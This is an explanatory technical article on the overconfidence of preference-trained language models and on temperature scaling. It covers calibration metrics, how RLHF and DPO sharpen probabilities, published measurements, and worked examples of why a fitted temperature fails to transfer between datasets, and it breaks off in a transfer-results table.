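# Calibrating aligned language models: temperature scaling after training versus calibration during training

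## Confidence, calibration and the overconfidence of aligned models

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the text is a question, the probability of the answer can serve as the model's confidence, which people and programs use to decide whether to accept the answer, check it or discard it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level.

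Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. They pretrain a base model on a large body of text, then train it further on example conversations and human preferences to produce an aligned model. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, but aligned models tend to be overconfident, meaning the probabilities they assign to their answers are higher than their accuracy justifies. Temperature scaling, the common fix, divides the finished model's raw scores by a single number chosen on questions with known answers. That number often works well only for the kind of question used to choose it, and most of the newer methods were developed to address this problem.

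### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7.

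Most calibration research uses multiple-choice questions, since these have one right answer and a short list of wrong ones. The prompt contains the question and four options labelled A to D, plus an instruction to reply with a single letter, and the experimenter reads off the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Some of the probability always lands elsewhere, for instance on "The". Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, remove this remainder by dividing each letter's probability by the sum of all four. Say the letters get 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which leaves 0.25 for other tokens. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. The model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.60. (A softmax over the four logits alone gives the same result.)

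The renormalisation can change how well calibrated a base model appears. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used the raw probabilities of the answer letters and found that base models often put little probability on any letter, because they have no particular tendency to begin a reply with one. This makes them look underconfident. Adding five worked examples to the prompt corrected the format and removed most of the apparent miscalibration. A base model's measured calibration can therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

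Besides its token probabilities, a model can express confidence in what it writes, by stating "I am 80% sure", hedging, or declining to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Temperature scaling acts on logits, so it corrects the token probabilities.

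### Measuring the error

Write $\hat p$ for the model's confidence in its top answer. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \hat p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

No finite test contains enough answers at exactly 0.73 to check this, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error of the top answer, conf-ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each of the $M$ bins weighted by the number of answers in it:

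$$\text{conf-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Ten bins are usual; three are enough to see how it works. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
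| 0.25–0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 30 | 0.65 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The last column adds up to a conf-ECE of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the top bin, where the model is 95% confident and right 70% of the time. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin, and that gap also adds to the error because the formula takes absolute values. This is why the conf-ECE is slightly larger than the difference between average confidence (0.75) and overall accuracy (0.62). For the same reason, an underconfident model could also have a conf-ECE of 0.15, so one has to look at the bins to see the direction of the error.

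The classwise error, cw-ECE, also covers the options that the model did not choose. For option A, the calculation bins the probability of A over all questions, whether or not A was the top answer, and compares it with the share of questions in each bin whose right answer is A. It does the same for B, C and D, then averages the four results. This can expose a bias towards particular letters. If a model always has 70% confidence in its top answer, but is right 60% of the time when it picks A and 80% of the time when it picks D, the two errors can cancel out, leaving a conf-ECE of zero but a cw-ECE above zero. A cw-ECE lower than the conf-ECE does not indicate better calibration, because cw-ECE averages over many small probabilities on unlikely options and so is on a different scale. For one DPO-aligned version of Llama 3.1 that Xiao and colleagues tested, conf-ECE was 0.195 and cw-ECE was 0.095.

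Low error on either measure is not enough to make a model useful. On a test where each letter is correct a quarter of the time, a model that assigns 25% to all four options on every question has zero error on both measures, because its confidence and accuracy are both 25%, yet it does no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned four models on a calibration loss alone. Conf-ECE fell to between 0.0002 and 0.013, but accuracy fell to between 23% and 28%. Anyone who reports a calibration error should therefore report accuracy next to it.

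### How preference training sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Left alone, this would drag the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point, which goes by the name of reference model:

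$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this movement more heavily.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains on the pairs themselves, each made up of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and maximises

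$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, DPO widens the gap between the two responses, counted from where the reference model had it.

The RLHF objective has an exact solution if one supposes that the model can represent any distribution. Since the divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the whole objective equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\bigl(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\bigr)$. Up to a constant this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A divergence is smallest when its two distributions are the same, so the best model is

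$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a small $\beta$ greatly magnifies differences in reward. Suppose that human raters prefer the first of two responses 70 to 30, and that the difference in reward is the logarithm of those odds, $\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$. Developers commonly set up reward models this way. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' 70%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $(7/3)^{10}$, about 4,800 to 1, and the first response gets 99.98% of the probability. If the reference model already favors the first response 70 to 30, even $\beta = 1$ raises its probability to 84%, because the preference is counted twice.

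Sharpening isn't inevitable. If the reward favours a response to which the reference model assigned low probability, lowering $\beta$ at first brings that response's probability closer to that of a likelier one. But at small $\beta$ the response with the highest reward gets almost all the probability, however likely it was under the reference model.

DPO targets the same solution but has a further problem. A preference dataset usually records one verdict per pair, not how divided the raters would have been. For a pair with a single verdict, the expression above keeps growing as the model puts more probability on the preferred response, so it does not peak at 70%.

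This result is called preference collapse, meaning that the model's relative probability for the preferred response, $\pi(y_w|x)/(\pi(y_w|x)+\pi(y_l|x))$, is larger than the share of people who prefer it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse extends from pairs of responses to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. This is plausible, and the calibration plots of DPO-aligned models are consistent with it. But the step from whole responses to single letters is the least secure part of the argument, because the formula describes responses that the reward model scores, and preference data may not include exam questions.

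He and colleagues give a different explanation that does not depend on a reward. They split the probability of an answer into two factors: the probability of replying in a certain format (such as a bare letter rather than "Let's think step by step") and the probability of the answer given that format. Alignment is supposed to change the first. They argue that ordinary training does not separate the two, so teaching the model to reply like an assistant also shifts the probabilities among the answers. They tested this with small synthetic fine-tuning schemes and concluded that conflating the two factors is one reason aligned models are overconfident.

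The two explanations differ on when overconfidence should appear. If preference collapse causes it, it should appear when RLHF or DPO begins, whereas supervised fine-tuning on example answers could be enough if the format is the cause.

### What the measurements show

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, it documented that RLHF hurt the model's calibration, whereas base models had been reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. But comparing a model before and after post-training cannot show which part of the process was responsible.

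Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined each training stage separately. For pretraining they used Pythia, a family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Calibration improved with size and, for the most part, with longer training. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the Pythia models were barely better than chance at every size, but calibration error fell with size because the larger models were less confident in their guesses. This is a real improvement, but of the same kind that a model could achieve by assigning 25% confidence to every answer.

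Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions, which worsened its calibration. Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, did more harm than the same quantity of conversations written by volunteers, which they attribute to the greater variety of the human data. Training for more epochs (passes through the data) generally made calibration worse. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, limited the decline to around 0.001 per epoch in many cases.

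In one study, adding RLHF to the Alpaca model did no significant further damage to calibration over three epochs. I think this is only weak evidence against the view that RLHF causes overconfidence, because the experiment used one small model, the rankings came from GPT-4 instead of people, and the RLHF stage used LoRA, which the same study had found to protect calibration.

He and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training can each damage calibration, depending on the training pipeline. They compared Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters with their aligned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven datasets, and the aligned model had the higher calibration error at every size. Worked examples in the prompt corrected the base models' calibration but made little difference to the aligned models'. The researchers also tracked two training pipelines stage by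 stage on MMLU. In Alpaca-Farm, which starts from LLaMA-7B, confidence rose during supervised fine-tuning and kept rising during PPO. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and then jumped with DPO. The fine-tuned Mistral model, before DPO, was the only aligned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. "RLHF causes overconfidence" is therefore too simple, because supervised fine-tuning can cause it without any preference training.

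Newer measurements still find overconfidence in most of the post-trained models tested. Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 questions drawn from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science). *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three more. All values below are uncorrected.

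| Model | Calibration error of the top answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B (DPO) | 0.195 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.201 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Olmo 2-7B (DPO) | 0.156 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.108 | Luo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.167 | Luo and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.238 | Luo and colleagues |

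The Tulu model answered 62% of its questions correctly. If all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 82%. The largest model in the table has the largest calibration error, so the benefit of size that Zhu and colleagues saw in pretraining does not always hold after post-training, although seven models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

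Xiao and colleagues chose their four models for their poor calibration, so the upper half of the table shows how bad calibration can get, not what is typical. They also describe Vicuna as aligned by RLHF, but in their appendix they describe it as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. On that description, its error is evidence about supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls overconfidence the predominant calibration failure of aligned models, but it shares several authors with the 2025 paper and uses the same four models, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

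The clearest exception is the official Llama-3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues left it out because it showed decent calibration in their tests, but they give no figure. Luo and colleagues' 0.108 for the Instruct version is the lowest error in the table, though 11 points is still a lot for someone acting on the model's confidence. The two groups may not have used the same checkpoint or questions. The Tulu model comes from the same Llama 3.1 family, but its error is nearly twice as large, which suggests that the training recipe matters a great deal.

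Luo and colleagues also looked at where the extra confidence comes from. They converted the internal state at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained Instruct version into probabilities over the options, then measured how far apart the two models' probabilities were. On questions where both models gave the same answer, the probabilities stayed close through the layers, but the Instruct model finished with higher confidence. The two models have the same accuracy on those questions, so the increase cannot be justified by more correct answers. Some of it may still be justified, because questions on which two models agree are probably easier than average, and the base model may have been underconfident on them. Where the models disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

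*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a failed attempt to cause miscalibration by rewarding Qwen3-8B for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. After two epochs, calibration error had risen by 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Two epochs is little training, so the result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of miscalibration, but it shows that a badly chosen reward need not ruin calibration at once.

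There is less evidence for commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A calibrated model would answer all of those questions correctly. Temperature scaling cannot correct these values if only the recorded probabilities are available, because a probability of zero on the other options stays zero at any temperature.

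The largest gap in the evidence concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, state that both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning put the calibration of pretrained models at risk, but they cite Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) for this and measure nothing themselves. Poor calibration is to be expected, because the reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time the model writes its final letter, so that letter's probability will be near 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Developers could fill much of this gap, but mostly they don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

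## How a temperature is fitted and what its value depends on

Temperature scaling became the usual correction for overconfident classifiers after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They worked with image and document classifiers, but the method needs only a list of logits and a right answer, so it applies unchanged to multiple-choice questions. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

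### The procedure

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in the model's training. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the finished model on each question and record the logits of the answer options.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the right answers.
4. Divide the logits of every new question by this $T$ before applying the softmax.

If $z_{i,j}$ is the logit of option $j$ on question $i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer, the scaled probabilities and the loss are

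$$p_{i,j}(T) = \frac{e^{z_{i,j}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i,y_i}(T)$$

The loss is small when the right answers get high probability, and it grows quickly for confident mistakes. A right answer with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one with 0.1 adds 2.30, and one with 0.01 adds 4.61. On average, the true probabilities give the lowest loss, so the loss is a sensible target for calibration. It also changes smoothly with $T$, whereas conf-ECE jumps whenever an answer crosses from one bin to the next.

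A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and as $T$ grows they all approach $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options. A temperature below 1 pushes them apart, and as $T$ approaches zero the top option's probability approaches 1. The method also works when only the probabilities are available, because raising each one to the power $1/T$ and renormalising gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. For example, if four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, then at $T=2$ we take the square root of each and divide it by the sum of the roots, which gives 0.42, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.14.

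Fitting the temperature takes very little compute. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the labels and running the model on the calibration set.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of dataset and network, and it lowered the calibration error in 18 of them. For a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant to each, raised the same network's error to 25.5% because it had to learn about 10,000 numbers from 5,000 pictures. Vector scaling gives each category its own multiplier and constant, but the multipliers it learned were nearly equal, so it amounted to a single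 temperature. In all these experiments the calibration and test sets came from the same source, and Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption of the method.

Temperature scaling minimises the same loss that developers commonly use to train classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro tentatively attribute the need for correction after training to overfitting. A large network can keep lowering its loss on the training data by becoming more confident, even when the extra confidence is wrong for new data, whereas fitting a single temperature carries little risk of overfitting. In training curves from 2017, the best temperature on CIFAR-100 kept rising as training went on, which is consistent with this explanation. Preference training is a further reason aligned models need correction. In either case, the fitted temperature applies to one version of a model and needs to be refitted after further training.

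### Where the minimum lies

The mathematics is simplest in terms of the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\ln \sum_j e^{\beta z_{i,j}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives the average of the logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_j p_{i,j}\, z_{i,j} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr)$$

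The second derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities, averaged over the questions. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$ and has no false minimum where a solver could get stuck. The loss may not be convex in $T$, but its graph still has at most one dip.

At the minimum the first derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_{i,j}\, z_{i,j}$$

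The left side is the mean logit of the correct answers. The right side is what that mean would be if the scaled probabilities were true. When a model is overconfident, the right side is larger, and raising $T$ lowers it until the two sides are equal. Guo and colleagues also showed that temperature scaling gives the highest-entropy (most evenly spread) probabilities that satisfy this equation.

With two options the equation becomes easier to read. Let $g_i$ be the logit gap on question $i$, meaning the top option's logit minus the other's, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the top option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's confidence after scaling is $\sigma(g_i/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the condition is

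$$\sum_i g_i\, c_i = \sum_i g_i\, \sigma(g_i/T)$$

At the fitted temperature, accuracy equals confidence when each question is weighted by its logit gap, so a question with a gap of 4 counts four times as much as one with a gap of 1. The temperature therefore depends on how often the model is right and how large its gaps are.

The equation sometimes has no usable solution. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model gets every question in the calibration set right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the model becomes completely certain. This can easily happen with a small set, since a model with 90% accuracy has a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 questions. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which at least prevents the fit from adding confidence. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) assumes in a proof that the right answers' logits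 are higher on average than the logits of all the options. If they are not, no finite positive temperature minimizes the loss, which is lowest when every option has the same probability.

Even with an adequate calibration set, $T$ is an estimate. Suppose every question has two options and a gap of 4, and the model's true accuracy is 90%. A calibration set of 1,000 questions will usually show an accuracy between 88% and 92%, which gives temperatures from 2.0 to 1.6. With 100 questions, the accuracy will usually be between about 84% and 96%, which gives temperatures from 2.4 to 1.3. More labels narrow this range, but they cannot help if the model's accuracy on the target dataset is different.

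Mattei and Loureiro describe a method by Clarté and colleagues, who choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy instead of minimising the negative log-likelihood. The two methods agree if every question has the same gap. Otherwise they can differ, because matching the averages gives each question equal weight.

### What a temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Developers value this guarantee. Mattei and Loureiro proved that any other correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds constants will change the top answer for some inputs, so a more flexible method that always keeps the answers has to be nonlinear.

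For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot remove a preference for a particular letter. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) shows that temperature scaling is a special case of a broader method, Dirichlet calibration, with one multiplier shared by all the options and every added constant set to zero. Correcting a letter bias requires an added constant. If a model adds 1 to the logit of A on every question, then A gets 73% of the probability when A and B should each get 50%. At $T=2$, A still gets 62%. Only an infinite temperature would bring it to 50%, and that would make all the options equally likely on every question.

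With more than two options, though, a temperature can change the order of confidence between questions. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.398, 0.001 and 0.001 on one question, and 0.62, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12 on another. The model starts out slightly more confident on the second, but at $T=2$ its confidence is 0.53 on the first and 0.42 on the second, because flattening the probabilities moves more of the total to three moderately likely alternatives than to a single strong one. A program that sends the less confident answer to a human reviewer would now send the second instead of the first.

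A temperature fitted on single letters also does not carry over directly to longer answers. Many language-model interfaces let users set a temperature to make the text more or less varied. The model then divides the logits by that temperature at every token, which is different from applying one temperature to the probability of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token model in which raising the temperature can make the complete output more predictable, because it shifts probability to a first token after which the second is easy to predict.

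### The same logits, different accuracy

A temperature clearly fails to transfer between two datasets when the model is equally confident on both but more accurate on one. Suppose every question has two options whose logits differ by 4. The model's uncorrected confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.982$ on every question, but its accuracy is 90% on the easier dataset and 60% on the harder one.

When the gap is constant, it cancels from the optimality condition, which leaves $\sigma(g/T) = a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. Solving for the temperature gives

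$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

On the easier dataset this is $4/\ln 9 = 1.82$. On the harder dataset it is $4/\ln 1.5 = 9.87$, more than five times as high, although the logits are identical. Each temperature gives perfect calibration on its own dataset. The errors change as follows when someone uses it on the other:

| Temperature | Confidence | Error on easier set (90% accuracy) | Error on harder set (60% accuracy) |
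|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 1.82 (fitted on easier set) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 9.87 (fitted on harder set) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3.64 (fitted on both, equally mixed) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Applying each dataset's temperature to the other gives an error of 0.30 in both cases. On the harder dataset, this is still lower than the original error of 0.38. On the easier dataset, it is nearly four times the original error of 0.08, and the model goes from overconfident to badly underconfident.

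Average accuracy on a mixture of both datasets is 75%, so fitting on the mixture gives a temperature of $4/\ln 3 = 3.64$ and a confidence of 0.75 for every answer. Testing on the same mixture would give a conf-ECE of zero, because 75% of the answers are correct, even though confidence is 15 points too low on one dataset and 15 points too high on the other. A model can therefore score well on a pooled benchmark while being poorly calibrated on every dataset in the pool.

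The best temperature also depends on the number of options. If each question has four options, and the three lower ones share the same logit, the formula becomes $T = g/\ln\bigl(3a/(1-a)\bigr)$. With the same gap of 4, the best temperatures are 1.21 at 90% accuracy and 2.66 at 60%. A temperature fitted on yes-or-no questions may therefore be wrong for four-option questions of the same difficulty.

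In real datasets, the gaps vary and are usually smaller on questions the model finds hard. If they shrank by the right amount, the same temperature would work on both datasets. In the example, the harder set would need a gap of 0.74 instead of 4 for $T = 1.82$ to give 60% confidence. Preference collapse can weaken this adjustment. The stronger the collapse, the less the gaps reflect difficulty, and the more the best temperature depends on accuracy alone.

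*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) builds on the same dependence. It treats difficulty as the property the calibration set should share with the target dataset. It fits one correction on easy data and another on hard data, then blends them according to how far the target dataset appears to have shifted.

### The same accuracy curve, a different mix of questions

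A fitted temperature can also fail to transfer when the model is equally accurate on both datasets at any given logit gap. Suppose that on every dataset the model is right 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 80% of the time when the gap is 4. The questions with a gap of 1 need no correction, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Those with a gap of 4 need $T = 4/\ln 4 = 2.89$. A dataset that contains both kinds has to settle for a compromise, which depends on the proportions:

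| Share of questions with a gap of 4 | Fitted $T$ | conf-ECE before | conf-ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 2.49 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 2.83 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| 100% | 2.89 | 0.182 | 0 |

Only the mix of questions changes from row to row, yet the fitted temperature almost triples. It rises fastest at the start because the larger gaps carry more weight in the fit. Using the temperature of 2.83, fitted on the dataset with 90% large gaps, on the dataset with 10% large gaps raises conf-ECE there from 0.018 to 0.13.

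In the 10% row, the temperature makes calibration worse on the same data used to fit it. Most of the questions were already calibrated, but the few with large gaps included confident mistakes, which log-likelihood penalizes heavily. Raising $T$ to 1.43 reduces the penalty for those mistakes and lowers the total loss from 0.606 to 0.594, but makes the model underconfident on the other 90% of questions. Choosing $T$ to match average confidence to accuracy would give $T = 1.11$ and a conf-ECE of 0.035, which is better than the fitted temperature but still worse than no correction.

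Guo and colleagues' one failure looks like a mild version of this. On Reuters, a collection of news articles, the temperature lowered the loss from 0.102 to 0.099 but raised the calibration error from 0.85% to 0.91%. The increase is small enough to be noise, as Guo and colleagues suggest. It's still worth computing conf-ECE with and without the correction on held-out data from the same source before testing whether the temperature transfers.

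Two theoretical papers show that a better fitting procedure would not remove the problem. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) constructs a two-class problem in which the true probability follows different curves in different regions of scores, and proves that every $T > 0$ leaves some calibration error.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, choose the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities. They consider models that are very confident on all their training data, and datasets in which some inputs could belong to either of two classes. Even the best possible temperature leaves an error that grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, and when there are many classes, the result is essentially no better than guessing.

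A four-option version shows why. The model is nearly certain of A and gives B, C and D the same low logit, but A and B are each correct half the time. A temperature can lower A's probability to 50%, but B, C and D then split the other half equally, so B gets about 17% instead of 50%. No temperature can raise B above C and D, because all three have the same logit.

In this example, the top answer is perfectly calibrated, with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem concerns the whole set of probabilities, so it is a stronger warning for people who use the probabilities of all four options than for those who only need the top answer's confidence.

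Their experiments are less convincing than the theorem. They trained an image network to separate two overlapping clouds of random points. At the greatest overlap, the calibration error was 0.47 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.19 for Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels, without a temperature. But the loss after temperature scaling was 4.30. With two classes, a very high temperature gives a loss of about $\ln 2 = 0.69$ on any data, so a properly fitted temperature should do no worse than that, apart from sampling noise. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, the loss after temperature scaling was 5.50, also worse than the 4.61 that equal probabilities would give. The fitting probably stopped well short of the best temperature, which exaggerates the advantage of Mixup. Neither the theorem nor the experiments involve language models.

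### When one temperature would be enough

These examples suggest what it would take for a single temperature to work everywhere. For two options, there has to be one number $T^*$ such that, on every dataset and at every gap $g$,

$$P(\text{top answer is right} \mid g) = \sigma(g/T^*)$$

Taking the log-odds of both sides gives a more convenient form:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right} \mid g)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid g)} = \frac{g}{T^*}$$

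On a plot of the log-odds of a correct answer against the logit gap, the points for every dataset must lie on the same straight line through the origin, with slope $1/T^*$. The datasets in the previous table share a curve, but it isn't a straight line through the origin. The easier and harder datasets before them don't share a curve, since their log-odds at a gap of 4 are 2.20 and 0.41. With more than two options, it is enough for the true probabilities of all the options to equal $\text{softmax}(z/T^*)$ for every set of logits $z$ on every dataset.

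When the condition holds, the fitted temperature does not depend on the mix of questions. The scaled probabilities are correct at each gap, so the expected logit equals the true average at each gap, and the optimality condition is satisfied for any mix. If the condition fails, two datasets may still happen to have the same fitted temperature, but a third may have a different one.

There is little reason to expect the condition to hold exactly. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) finds no justification, in the two-class case, for assuming that the right correction is a multiple of the logit with no added constant. It recommends testing more flexible corrections, including one with a constant and one with a quadratic term. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does when the best correction is generally nonlinear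 even in simple cases. Part of the answer may be that a fitted temperature only has to be right on average for the gaps common in one dataset, and a straight line can approximate almost any smooth curve over a short range.

Jin and colleagues state that a given model may have no universal temperature. In one case they report, a temperature fitted on another domain raised a model's conf-ECE from 0.18 to 0.25. They propose three possible reasons: a single number is too restrictive, the model's weights are fixed, and the temperature overfits the calibration set. Overfitting seems the least likely, because with 1,000 calibration questions the sampling error in one parameter is small compared with the differences in the examples above.

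The restriction to a single number matters when datasets share a curve that is not a straight line. A more flexible function of the logits, fitted on enough data, could follow that curve and would then transfer between the datasets. But if the model produces the same logits on two datasets and is right 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other, every function of the logits gives both the same confidence. Correcting this requires either other information, such as the task or the text of the question, or training that changes the weights so that the logits reflect the difference in accuracy.

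## How well a fitted temperature carries over to other datasets

To test whether a temperature transfers, an experimenter fits it on one dataset, applies it to a target dataset, and compares the calibration error there without temperature scaling, with the imported temperature, and with a temperature fitted on the target dataset itself. The imported temperature was worth using if it gives a lower error than no scaling, but if the temperature fitted on the target dataset gives a much lower error still, it would have been worth collecting labels for that dataset.

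According to He and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that a single temperature, specified in advance, could effectively reduce the miscalibration of aligned models. If this held for every dataset, developers could publish one temperature with each model, and users would not need a calibration set. Results in later experiments were more mixed, and they generally got worse the less the new dataset resembled the one used to fit the temperature.

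### From exam questions to other exam questions

Xiao and colleagues ran the mildest test. They calibrated four aligned models on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then tested them on 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a collection of difficult school science questions for grades 3 to 9. The format stayed the same, with four options and a single letter as the answer, and OpenBookQA already covers school science. The temperature lowered conf-ECE for all four models:

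| Model | Same sources, before | Same sources, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

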